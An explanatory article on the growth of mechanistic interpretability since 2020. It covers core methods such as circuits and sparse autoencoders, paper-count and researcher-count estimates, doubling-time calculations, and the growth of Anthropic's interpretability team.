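# The growth of mechanistic interpretability as a research field since 2020

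## What mechanistic interpretability is and how a field's growth is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the computation inside it. A benchmark records a network's answers, and a saliency map marks which parts of the input influenced them, but neither describes the steps in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that those steps matter for safety because two networks can give identical answers in a test but compute them quite differently, one of them by a shortcut that fails in new conditions. A handful of people worked under the field's present name in 2020, and several hundred did by 2025. How fast the field grew depends on who counts as a member and what is being counted, and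 both questions are hard to understand without knowing something about the research.

### Weights, activations and reverse engineering

A neural network is a calculation made up of many small steps. It receives an image or a piece of text as a list of numbers. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own set of weights, adds up the products and passes on the total, called its activation. In many networks, a negative total becomes zero. The neurons in the next layer do the same with the activations they receive. The last layer's numbers are the answer, such as a score for each kind of animal that a photograph might show. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while each new input produces new activations.

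Developers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but they don't write its weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over a great many examples to reduce errors. The result is a file of millions or billions of numbers that performs the task but comes with no explanation of how it works. Reverse engineering means working out that explanation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes a 2021 definition by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who likened this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

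*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps. Researchers first break the network into simpler parts, then propose what each part does, then test the proposal. If the test fails, they need a better division or a better proposal. This work is in one respect easier than studying a brain because, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, researchers can record every neuron in the network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

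### Curve detectors: features and circuits

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 with around 10,000 neurons. Its developers trained it to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds, without any labels for curves. Yet one of its early layers contains a family of neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is devoted to the disputed question of whether such neurons really detect curves. It concentrates on one neuron, which is active in 11% of cases. Without seeing the neuron's activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves of the wrong orientation and images with no curve. The labels separated cleanly by how strongly the neuron had responded. Simple drawings of curves raised its activation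 to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. The evidence is weaker at low activations, which are far more common. When the team weighted each image by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%, and the team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images.

A curve at a given orientation is an example of a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents internally. To explain how the network computes this feature, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked at the weights that lead into a curve detector from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. Each connection is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The positive weights lie along an arc, so small curves that line up along it excite the later neuron, while small curves of the opposite orientation inhibit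 it. A *circuit* is a set of features, and the weights that connect them, that together do an identifiable job.

If researchers have understood the circuit, they should be able to build it themselves, which is a fairly demanding test of the explanation. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a small artificial network by hand, using principles they had learned from the original network. The artificial network's neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the original ones do, across a range of radii and orientations.

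### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they quickly make circuits hard to analyze. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections. Their explanation was superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a *direction*, meaning a particular combination of activations across many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few of the features occur at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, though it has shaped most of the field's methods since.

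A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It receives the activations **x** of one layer, expresses them as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and so produces a reconstruction **x̂**. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, training minimises

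‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where **c** lists how strongly each dictionary direction is active and α sets the price of activity. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of **c** to zero. One direction they found in a small language model was active mostly on apostrophes, and when they removed it, the prediction that fell furthest was an "s" as the next piece of text. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reported a layer of 512 neurons that split into more than 4,000 features, among them DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The method also works on the older example. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 leave gaps, orientations for which no single neuron exists, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found several of the absent detectors as directions spread over other neurons. Not every direction that a sparse autoencoder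 returns is so well behaved, and Barez and colleagues warn that many may play no causal part in the network's behaviour.

A *probe* is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's activations. Researchers choose the property in advance, such as whether a word is a noun. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Whether much of the older research belongs to the field depends on this distinction between presence and use.

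### The starting point in 2020

*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, and opened a series of short articles that took InceptionV1 apart piece by piece. It put forward three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
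3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They supported the first two with worked examples, but for the third, universality, they had only anecdotal evidence, such as curve detectors in four image models.

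The essay has six authors, all then at OpenAI. According to its credits, Chris Olah began trying to read mechanisms from weights in 2018, Gabriel Goh extended the work, Cammarata took it to larger circuits, and Ludwig Schubert analysed a second family of neurons. The other two, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, built tools. The journal's open chat group, which had a channel for the project, had more than 600 members by January 2021, according to *Curve Circuits*. A count of the field at its start could therefore be four (excluding the two who built tools), six, or more than 600. Six is the most defensible count for the founding project, since joining a chat group shows little more than interest, but it leaves out everyone who was doing similar work elsewhere.

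Barez and colleagues trace the field's history back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular kinds of network could and could not represent. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks could learn interpretable features distributed over many neurons. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised an image classifier and found edges in its early layers and more complex patterns deeper in. Others found neurons that tracked quotation marks and brackets in text, and from 2016 to 2019 researchers in natural language processing used probes to catalogue the grammatical information in language models. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, then the usual way of explaining image classifiers. The distinction was real within computer vision, but when the circuits researchers turned to language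 models in 2021, others had already been pursuing much the same aims there for years.

### Four senses of "mechanistic"

This history left the word "mechanistic" with four meanings, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Two are technical and concern what a paper does, while two are cultural and concern the research community around it. In the narrow cultural sense, they count a paper as part of the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the subject through that community or through associated circles concerned with AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

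Three studies show how much the choice of definition matters. In 2017 Yossi Adi and colleagues trained probes to recover facts such as sentence length from a network's representation of a sentence. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues changed a neural network's internal activations and measured the effect on its output. They were among the first to apply this method, now called activation patching, to a neural network. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and help to predict that the word that followed it will come next.

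| Sense | What it covers | Adi's probes (2017) | Vig's patching (2020) | Induction heads (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a network's internals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the mechanistic interpretability community | No | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

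The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. Some researchers want a stricter technical sense that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads don't meet it because they are only one stage of such a path. The cultural senses are also unclear. In 2022 Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher in the field, wrote a guide that counted activation patching as mechanistic and attributed it to a paper on ROME, a model-editing method. But the guide placed ROME itself outside the field, even though ROME uses activation patching.

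Plain probes are the largest borderline case, because so many people have used them. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic study to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe alone fails the second requirement, but researchers can meet it by altering the direction the probe found and showing that the model's behaviour changes. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, note that other authors now often class probing as mechanistic without any such condition. This inconsistency complicated their search of publication databases. Some search terms missed relevant papers that didn't use the word "mechanistic", and others returned papers on mechanisms in biology or engineering unrelated to neural networks.

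The spread of the label itself makes the field's growth harder to measure. Many natural language processing researchers adopted the term to show that they were part of the conversation, so a count of work that researchers label mechanistic can rise even if nobody has started new research. A broad technical definition avoids this problem but gives a much larger starting count. Either definition can be reasonable if it stays the same at both ends of the comparison. Comparing a narrow count for 2020 with a broad one for 2025 would measure the change of definition along with the growth.

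### Inputs, activity and results

Once the field's boundary is settled, its growth can be measured by its inputs, activity or results. *Inputs* are the people, money, computing power and experienced supervisors' time that go into research. *Activity* is what researchers visibly do with these, such as writing papers and holding workshops. *Results* are what the work achieves, for example an explanation that survives testing or a method that catches a fault other methods miss.

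A field's inputs, activity and results can grow at different rates. The number of papers can double while the number of researchers stays level, if each project becomes smaller or better software speeds up the experiments. A workshop can draw a larger crowd because people from neighbouring fields have grown curious. A field can also gain many more researchers and papers without making progress on its central problems. Activity is the easiest to count because it leaves public records. Inputs are harder because companies seldom publish how many people work on a topic, and many researchers divide their time. The usual way to account for divided time is to count full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two people who each spend half their time on interpretability count as one FTE but as two in a head count. Results are the hardest to measure because someone has to judge what a finding is worth.

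Measuring growth also requires distinguishing stocks, such as the number of people in a field at a given date, from flows, such as the number of papers written in a given year. A running total of papers can only go up, so a field can look healthy by that measure for years after the number written each year has started to fall.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Suppose a quantity goes from N_start to N_end over some number of years. The annual growth rate g is the constant yearly rate that would carry it from the first figure to the second:

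g = (N_end / N_start)^(1/years) − 1

After t years at that rate the quantity has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^t. Setting this factor equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

An invented field that grows from 20 researchers in 2020 to 320 in 2025 has a ratio of 16 over five years. The fifth root of 16 is about 1.74, so g is 74% a year. A common mistake is to use six years as the period because the dates span six calendar years, which would lower g to 59%. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.555, or 1.25 years. Counting doublings gives the same result, because a sixteenfold increase is four doublings, and four in five years is one every 15 months.

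The next table varies the invented case.

| Invented case | Start | End | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 20 | 320 | 74% | 1.25 years |
| Only 10 people at the start | 10 | 320 | 100% | 1 year |
| 40 people at the start | 40 | 320 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 180 earlier researchers added at both dates | 200 | 500 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| A large field that gains 300 people | 10,000 | 10,300 | 0.6% | 117 years |

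The first, fourth and fifth rows all describe 300 additional people. Growth rates divide by the starting number, so a modest increase produces a high percentage when that number is very small. The fourth row counts 180 people who used probes before 2020 as already in the field, which lowers the growth rate from 74% to 20% for the same 300 newcomers.

A small base also makes the growth rate sensitive to errors in the early count. If the count missed 20 people in 2020, the true rate would be 52% a year instead of 74%, but if it missed 20 in 2025, the true rate would be 76%. The early count is usually less well documented than the later one. A high rate in a field's first years is also a poor predictor of later growth. At 74% a year, the 320 researchers of 2025 would become 5,120 by 2030 and nearly 82,000 by 2035. Any percentage should therefore be reported with the absolute numbers at both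 dates.

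## The number of papers published each year

Estimates of how many papers the field produced in 2025 range from 100 to 657, mostly because they used different counting methods. The lowest estimate covers one keyword at five conferences, while the highest covers several search terms on a server where researchers post papers without peer review. Estimates of growth vary less, with counts over several years showing doubling times of eight to fourteen months.

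### Keywords at five conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish their most prominent work at conferences, not in journals. For *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) collected 80,814 papers from the main programmes of five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025: ACL (language processing), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning in general). They used a program called KeyBERT to choose keywords for each paper. KeyBERT represents the paper's text and a set of candidate phrases as lists of numbers, and favours the phrases whose numbers are most similar to the paper's. The researchers then merged variants of the same term, such as "LLM" and "large language model".

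They found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The yearly number therefore grew by a factor of 7.7 in two years. The square root of 7.7 is 2.77, which makes the annual growth rate 177%, and the doubling time is

ln 2 / ln 2.77 = 0.693 / 1.02 = 0.68 years,

or about eight months. Expansion of the conferences themselves explains only a small part of this, since the five together accepted 63% more papers in 2025 than in 2023. The small starting number is a bigger concern. If KeyBERT overlooked five relevant papers in 2023 and none in 2025, the true doubling time was nearly ten months.

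The 100 papers are probably an undercount, since papers on sparse autoencoders, circuits or probes may be listed under their own labels. Reinforcement learning, a much larger topic in the same data, had about 595 papers under its plain label in 2025, but about 1,202 once Khanbayov and Kurban added sub-topics such as deep and offline reinforcement learning. If the label for mechanistic interpretability misses a similar share of papers, the real number for 2025 would be closer to 200.

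The collection also leaves out workshop papers and the "Findings" series, where ACL publishes papers that it accepts but doesn't place in its main programme. New topics often appear in these venues first. Leaving them out affects the measured growth rate as well as the yearly counts, because a field will seem to grow when its researchers move from workshops to main programmes, even if they write no more than before. Some of the jump from 27 to 100 could be due to this shift.

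### The projection for 2027

Khanbayov and Kurban project that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year at these conferences by 2027. This range implies a doubling time of 10 to 15 months, a marked slowdown from the 2023–2025 rate, which would bring the number to about 770. They expect a long, fairly flat curve because demand for explanations should keep rising as people use large models in medicine, law and national security.

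The projection also draws on an early-warning test for topics that are about to surge. A topic passes if it meets four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

The researchers checked this test by setting its thresholds with data up to 2021 and applying them to 223 topics as they stood in 2022. They then looked at which topics reached at least three times their 2022 level in any year up to 2025. Thirty topics (13.5%) did, and the test had flagged 19 of them, or 63%. It flagged 71 topics in all, so 27% of the flagged topics tripled, twice the rate across all topics. Many of the topics flagged wrongly had been growing quickly in 2022 and then levelled off. Federated learning, for instance, peaked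 at 2.5 times its 2022 level and contrastive learning at 2.1 times.

A topic with 100 papers would have to triple to reach 300, the bottom of the projected range. In the trial, about a quarter of flagged topics tripled, and they had three years to do it, not two. Mechanistic interpretability may be more likely to triple than most flagged topics, since its 3.7-fold growth in 2025 was well above the threshold. The expected delay between first appearance and surge, about two years on average, is also weakly supported because it comes from five topics that the researchers already knew had surged. They describe the test as a screening tool and not a forecasting model, which seems right. It gives some reason to expect further growth in mechanistic interpretability, but hardly any to expect 300 papers rather than 200.

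### Citation databases

Journal-based databases give much lower numbers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, which mainly indexes journals and selected conference proceedings, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. That is again growth by a factor of 7.7 in two years, or a doubling time of about eight months, but one more paper in 2022 would have raised the doubling time to nine and a half months. The totals are also inconsistent, since the three yearly figures add up to 35 but the same article reports 24 results in the whole database on 17 April 2025.

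Much of the field's work never enters a publication database. Researchers published most of their early results on blogs and forums, and some still publish important ones on their own websites. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, which did much to popularise sparse autoencoders, appeared on the company's website. The logit lens, a widely used method that converts a language model's intermediate activations into next-word predictions, came from a 2020 blog post by a pseudonymous writer. A count of indexed publications includes only the later papers that use these methods, so it dates the activity too late.

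Other papers are in the databases but don't use the expected words. One of the milestones Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list for the field is a 2020 study that applied causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique, to the language model GPT-2. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" can easily miss work described in those terms, and many authors may not know the name. Searching for a related phrase barely helps, since "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning" returned five publications for 2024.

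Looser searches return many unrelated papers. Most of the results in PubMed, a medical database, concerned mechanisms in the body, such as a paper that combined machine learning with mechanistic models to study glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Separating such papers from research on neural networks would have required sorting through the results by hand. For their main chart, the two researchers therefore used a third database, Scopus, which let them include preprints, and compared results with and without requiring the term "machine learning".

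Both weaknesses affect the yearly totals more than the upward trend. The count of 23 publications in 2024 is a very poor measure of how much research took place that year, but it shows that the term had begun to appear in journals and formal proceedings, where it had hardly appeared in 2022.

### Preprints

Machine learning researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a public preprint server, before or instead of formal publication. ArXiv therefore includes more of the field's papers than conference programmes do, and includes them sooner. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data project published on the forum LessWrong, searched arXiv titles and abstracts for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing, and counted the results by submission date.

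| What was counted | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing (*A genealogy of AI safety*) | 34 | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 | 14 months |
| Papers with the keyword at five conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | – | – | – | 13 | 27 | 100 | 8 months |
| Web of Science publications with the term (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) | – | – | 3 | 9 | 23 | – | 8 months |

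The preprint series is the only one of the three that goes back to 2020. The number of preprints grew 19-fold in five years, an average of 81% a year. Growth was less regular than the steady exponential rise described in *A genealogy of AI safety*. The number doubled in 2021, rose by only 17% in 2022 and 54% in 2023, then doubled again in 2024 and grew more than 2.5-fold in 2025. From 2023 to 2025 the doubling time was ten months, fairly close to the eight months for conference papers.

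General growth in publishing contributed a little. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) estimates that computer-science papers on arXiv increased by about 25% a year in 2023–2025. At that rate, the 125 interpretability papers of 2023 would have become 196 in 2025, but the actual number was 657. Interpretability did not grow unusually fast compared with AI safety research, however. *A genealogy of AI safety* used a broader search for safety papers, counting each paper once, and found 351 from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025, an elevenfold increase. Interpretability papers increased 9.5-fold over the same four years.

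The totals depend heavily on the search terms. An earlier query included the bare word "interpretability", which matched papers from all over machine learning, and removing it cut the total severalfold. The current query still includes "probing", which papers also use in its everyday sense. This term strongly affects the starting figure too, since most of the 34 preprints from 2020 were probably about probes. Few people used the name "mechanistic interpretability" that year, and sparse autoencoders for language models were still three years away. The series uses the same fairly broad definition of the field in every year, so its growth rate is easier to interpret than its level.

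A hand-picked list gives a much smaller count. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a review of AI safety research, has 33 papers under "reverse engineering", which it defines as breaking a model into circuits, describing what they compute and testing their causal effects. It lists another 9 on extracting a model's hidden knowledge and 11 on detecting lies and deception. People who know the literature chose these papers, and they left out most of what a keyword search finds. Hundreds of papers in a year therefore need not mean hundreds of attempts to reverse-engineer a network.

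The best available breakdown by year for sparse autoencoders alone comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a literature survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026). The survey collected 199 records on the use of the method in language processing and kept 138 after removing duplicates and checking relevance. Of these, one dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026 (up to 12 October).

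Lamsiyah and colleagues warn, with good reason, against reading these numbers as a growth curve. Their search concentrated on 2024 to 2026, so it would have found few earlier papers even if there had been many. They also dated each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint cited in its 2025 conference version counts as a 2025 study. The figures do suggest that interest in the method held up in 2026. Most of the increase over 2025 came from work on speech and on models that combine text with other media, which went from 1 study to 11. The remaining areas had 52 studies in 2025 and 55 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

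### Safety papers at three conferences

Keyword searches depend on authors' choice of words. A language model can instead classify papers by subject from their abstracts. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a commercial language model, did this for all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. It first classified each paper as about AI safety or not, then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subject areas.

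It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Interpretability was the largest area with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. (The match with the 657 preprints of 2025 is a coincidence.) Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest area until 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

Only 215 of the safety papers, on any topic, date from 2019 to 2023, so at least 442 of the 657 interpretability papers, or two-thirds, must date from 2024 or later. The true proportion must be higher, since a substantial share of the early papers were about robustness and other areas.

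This count differs slightly in scope from the others. It includes interpretability research that isn't mechanistic if it is relevant to the safety of advanced AI, and it excludes mechanistic research that isn't relevant to safety, because papers on explainable AI in general went into a separate class. The line between the two classes is blurred, and a sentence or two about safety in the abstract may be enough for a paper to be counted. Authors have become more likely to mention safety as it has become a more common subject, so part of the rise may be a change in how they present their work.

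The papers give some indication of who is responsible for the growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link, through an author's affiliation or the acknowledgements, to an organisation, training programme or funder on a list of those active in AI safety. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable full text had one. The number of papers without such a link rose from 4 to 804, accounting for 85% of the total increase. The matching process missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, too few to change this pattern.

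Most of the recent growth in safety papers came from people outside the dedicated safety organisations, many of them presumably at universities. The figures cover all safety papers, and the split within interpretability could be different. But if it is similar, counting only the members of well-known safety teams would miss most of the people who now write interpretability conference papers.

### Is the rise mostly relabelling?

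Some of the growth in papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" must come from older lines of work adopting the name, as many researchers in natural language processing did. Barez and colleagues point out that today's search for circuits resembles 1990s studies that extracted simple step-by-step machines from recurrent neural networks. Sparse autoencoders also build directly on decades of research into sparse coding. A sceptic could argue that the number of people doing this kind of research has changed much less than the number using the name.

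Data from Khanbayov and Kurban count against the simplest version of this objection, that researchers merely swapped "interpretability" for "mechanistic interpretability". A swap should have made the broader keyword stall or decline as the narrower one took off, but "interpretability" reached 4.4 times its 2022 level by 2025. Their early-warning test missed this surge because the word was too old to count as a new topic. The total output of the five conferences grew 2.3-fold over the same three years, so interpretability's share of it very roughly doubled. If the peak came in 2025, the broader keyword doubled about every 17 months.

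This is good evidence that researchers within interpretability didn't simply replace one label with the other. It doesn't rule out the relabeling of work from outside interpretability. Someone who used to describe a paper as an analysis of sentence representations, without mentioning interpretability, may now use both words for the same kind of work. The two keywords may also overlap. KeyBERT can give a paper several keywords, and if many papers received both, part of the increase in the broader keyword is the increase in the narrower one.

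The preprint counts are a stronger check on relabelling because their search terms also cover probing and sparse autoencoders. Calling a probing paper "mechanistic" therefore doesn't change the total. That total grew 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, while the number of papers with the mechanistic label at the five conferences grew 7.7-fold. If the two figures are comparable, relabelling would explain a factor of about 1.5. This estimate is rough because conferences and preprint servers differ in other ways, such as the delay between writing and acceptance. Relabelled papers that would otherwise have matched none of the three search terms would also inflate the preprint total.

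Citation databases can't show whether the growth in mechanistic interpretability came from authors who previously used the term "explainable artificial intelligence". Web of Science recorded 1,963 publications on explainable artificial intelligence in 2024, up from 934 in 2022. The count for mechanistic interpretability rose by 20 over the same period. Even if all 20 had come from authors who switched terms, the loss would be too small to notice in the larger total.

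Most of the increase since 2023 seems to come from additional papers rather than relabelled research. Relabelling is a more serious problem for claims about the whole period since 2020, because hardly anyone used the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, although research on probes was already well established. The preprint series is the safest available count for the five-year comparison, and it doubled every 14 months.

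### Papers written with AI

The number of papers has become a weaker measure of research effort, because AI agents can now run experiments and write up the results with little human work. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, its programme chairs Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) ran each submission through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text reads as AI-generated, and found that such writing had become more common.

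Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and their growth accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase. The share of submissions from people who were first author on more than one rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both groups of papers scored above average for AI-generated text on Pangram, a detector. Pangram measures only style, so a high score could also come from a researcher who did the experiments by hand and had a language model polish the English. The rise in papers per person doesn't depend on the detector.

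Peer review removed much of this material. Arditi and colleagues found that papers that read as heavily AI-generated had a much lower acceptance rate. Among the spotlight papers, the workshop's top tier, more than 90% had under a quarter of their text flagged. Counts of accepted conference papers should therefore be less affected than counts of preprints, which aren't peer reviewed. The preprint series that is least vulnerable to relabelling is thus the most exposed to AI-generated papers. Its figures for the early 2020s are largely unaffected, but from 2026 on, a doubling in preprints may reflect a considerably smaller increase in the number of researchers.

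## Researchers and the teams that employ them

Counting researchers measures research effort more directly than counting papers, but nobody keeps a register of researchers in the field. Estimates for 2025 range from 120 to several hundred, up from a handful in 2020. The low figure is in full-time equivalents at ten organisations. The higher ones are much rougher and include academics elsewhere and people who spend only part of their time on the subject.

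### From a handful to hundreds

The number of interpretability researchers can only be estimated. They don't need a licence and have no professional body, and AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their research teams. Universities report staff by department, so a professor with two students working on circuits and four on something else appears only as a computer scientist. One method is to list employers and estimate how many people each assigns to the subject, but this leaves out everyone whose employer isn't on the list. Counting paper authors catches more people, but it gives a student who helped with one project the same weight as someone who has done nothing else for five years.

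Introducing Neel Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, Rob Wiblin informally estimated that mechanistic interpretability had grown from "probably a handful of people" five years earlier to "potentially hundreds" who were now involved. He hedged both numbers and gave no method for either, and "involved" could include someone who reads the papers and runs an experiment at weekends. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and was well placed to object, but didn't. The estimate is probably right to within a factor of about three, which is too imprecise to calculate a growth rate from.

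Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the field's make-up in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* but didn't give a number. He wrote that it included teams at several major AI companies, a few specialised companies, nonprofits, academics and independent researchers. Any count has to cover all of these groups, and academics and independent researchers are the hardest to find.

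### McAleese's count of safety organisations

Stephen McAleese published the most detailed count in September 2025, a list of 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research. McAleese found candidates with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each organisation's full-time equivalents (FTEs) from its website. The list includes each organisation's founding year and a single research category. It totals 645 FTEs, or 620 without the organisations that have closed. Ten of the organisations are categorised as "interpretability".

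| Organisation | Founding year in the list | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **122** |

That makes interpretability 19% of the 645. The total of 122 is less reliable than it looks, mainly because each organisation can have only one category. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs are under miscellaneous safety research and OpenAI's 15 are under the safety of language models, so the 122 includes no one from either company, although both do interpretability research. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are under interpretability, yet the company also has a separate alignment team, so either the 40 include people who work on other things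 or McAleese left out the other safety teams.

Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears twice in the list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The duplicate inflates the AI safety total but not the interpretability figure. Dropping one entry would raise interpretability's share of active staff from just under 20% to 20% or 21%, depending on which entry is wrong.

The missing academics matter far more. The list has two university groups under interpretability and omits, for example, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas's group at Harvard. A reader who works in academia objected that much safety research happens at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes in particular. McAleese agreed that the count measures the staff of AI safety organisations and is a proxy for the size of the field.

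The gap is probably large, judging by the number of papers. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 657 preprints on interpretability topics in 2025. If the 122 FTEs had produced all of them, each would have written more than five that year, which is hardly plausible for papers that usually have several authors. Most of the authors must have worked elsewhere, or on interpretability only part of the time. Some wrote about probes and may not consider themselves part of the field.

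### Why 21% a year is not the field's growth rate

McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical safety staff from 2010 to 2025 and found that it grew by 21% a year, doubling every 3.6 years. The number of organisations grew by 24% a year. Both rates cover technical AI safety as a whole rather than interpretability alone, and the period begins ten years before *Zoom In*.

The curve itself also has a problem. The list has only one staff figure per organisation, so the curve seems to assign each organisation its 2025 staff in every year since it was founded. The line therefore rises when a new organisation is founded, but not when an existing one hires. Anthropic, for instance, would have had 40 interpretability researchers in 2021, though the company reported only 18 in 2024. The totals have the same problem. Organisations founded by 2022 account for about 400 FTEs in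 the list, but McAleese's own estimate in 2022 was 300, though that estimate may have missed some organisations.

The two estimates McAleese made at the time, 300 in 2022 and 620 in 2025, imply growth of 27% a year. This is probably closer to the true rate for technical safety staff, but it covers only people at known safety organisations and is not specific to interpretability.

A direct estimate of growth in interpretability requires the number of researchers in 2020 and in 2025, and both are uncertain. The next table shows the doubling times for different pairs of estimates. For 2020, 6 is the number of people on the founding project at OpenAI, and 20 is a guess that allows for people doing similar work elsewhere. The 2025 figures are the 122 from McAleese's list and two interpretations of Wiblin's "hundreds".

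| People in 2020 | 122 in 2025 | 200 in 2025 | 500 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 20 | 23 months | 18 months | 13 months |

The number of researchers therefore probably doubled every 9 to 23 months. The number of preprints doubled every 14 months, which is within this range, but the range is so wide that the agreement is only weak support for the estimate. The counts of 20 researchers in 2020 and 122 in 2025 probably understate the growth, because the first includes an allowance for outsiders and the second omits most of them.

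### Anthropic

The largest team in McAleese's list grew out of the small OpenAI group that wrote *Zoom In*. Chris Olah worked on reverse engineering at Google before moving to OpenAI, then left in 2021 with Amodei and others to found Anthropic. Amodei recalls that they made interpretability central to the new company's direction and shifted its focus from image models to language models.

By June 2024 the team had 18 members in San Francisco, Boston, New York, Seattle and London. The number comes from Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), a recruitment post that sought at least five more senior engineers and two managers. According to the post, the team had needed few engineers when it studied tiny networks, but a sparse autoencoder for a larger network has to learn from an enormous number of recorded activations. By 2023 the team had 100 billion of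 them, at a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes in all.

Even shuffling these data was difficult. If the activations arrive in their original order, the autoencoder can learn patterns that come only from that order. The team first divided the work among many jobs, but each job had to read the whole dataset, which took hours at first and later days. The team then switched to a method in which each job reads and shuffles only its own share of the data and distributes it among smaller files. Further passes shuffle those files in the same way until each fits in one machine's memory. By May 2024 the team had found tens of millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model several orders of magnitude larger than the network it had studied the year before.

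Some of the team's growth went to work that the field had not previously needed. A larger share of the staff was now building the systems needed to study large models, so doubling the team did not double the number of attempts to explain a network.

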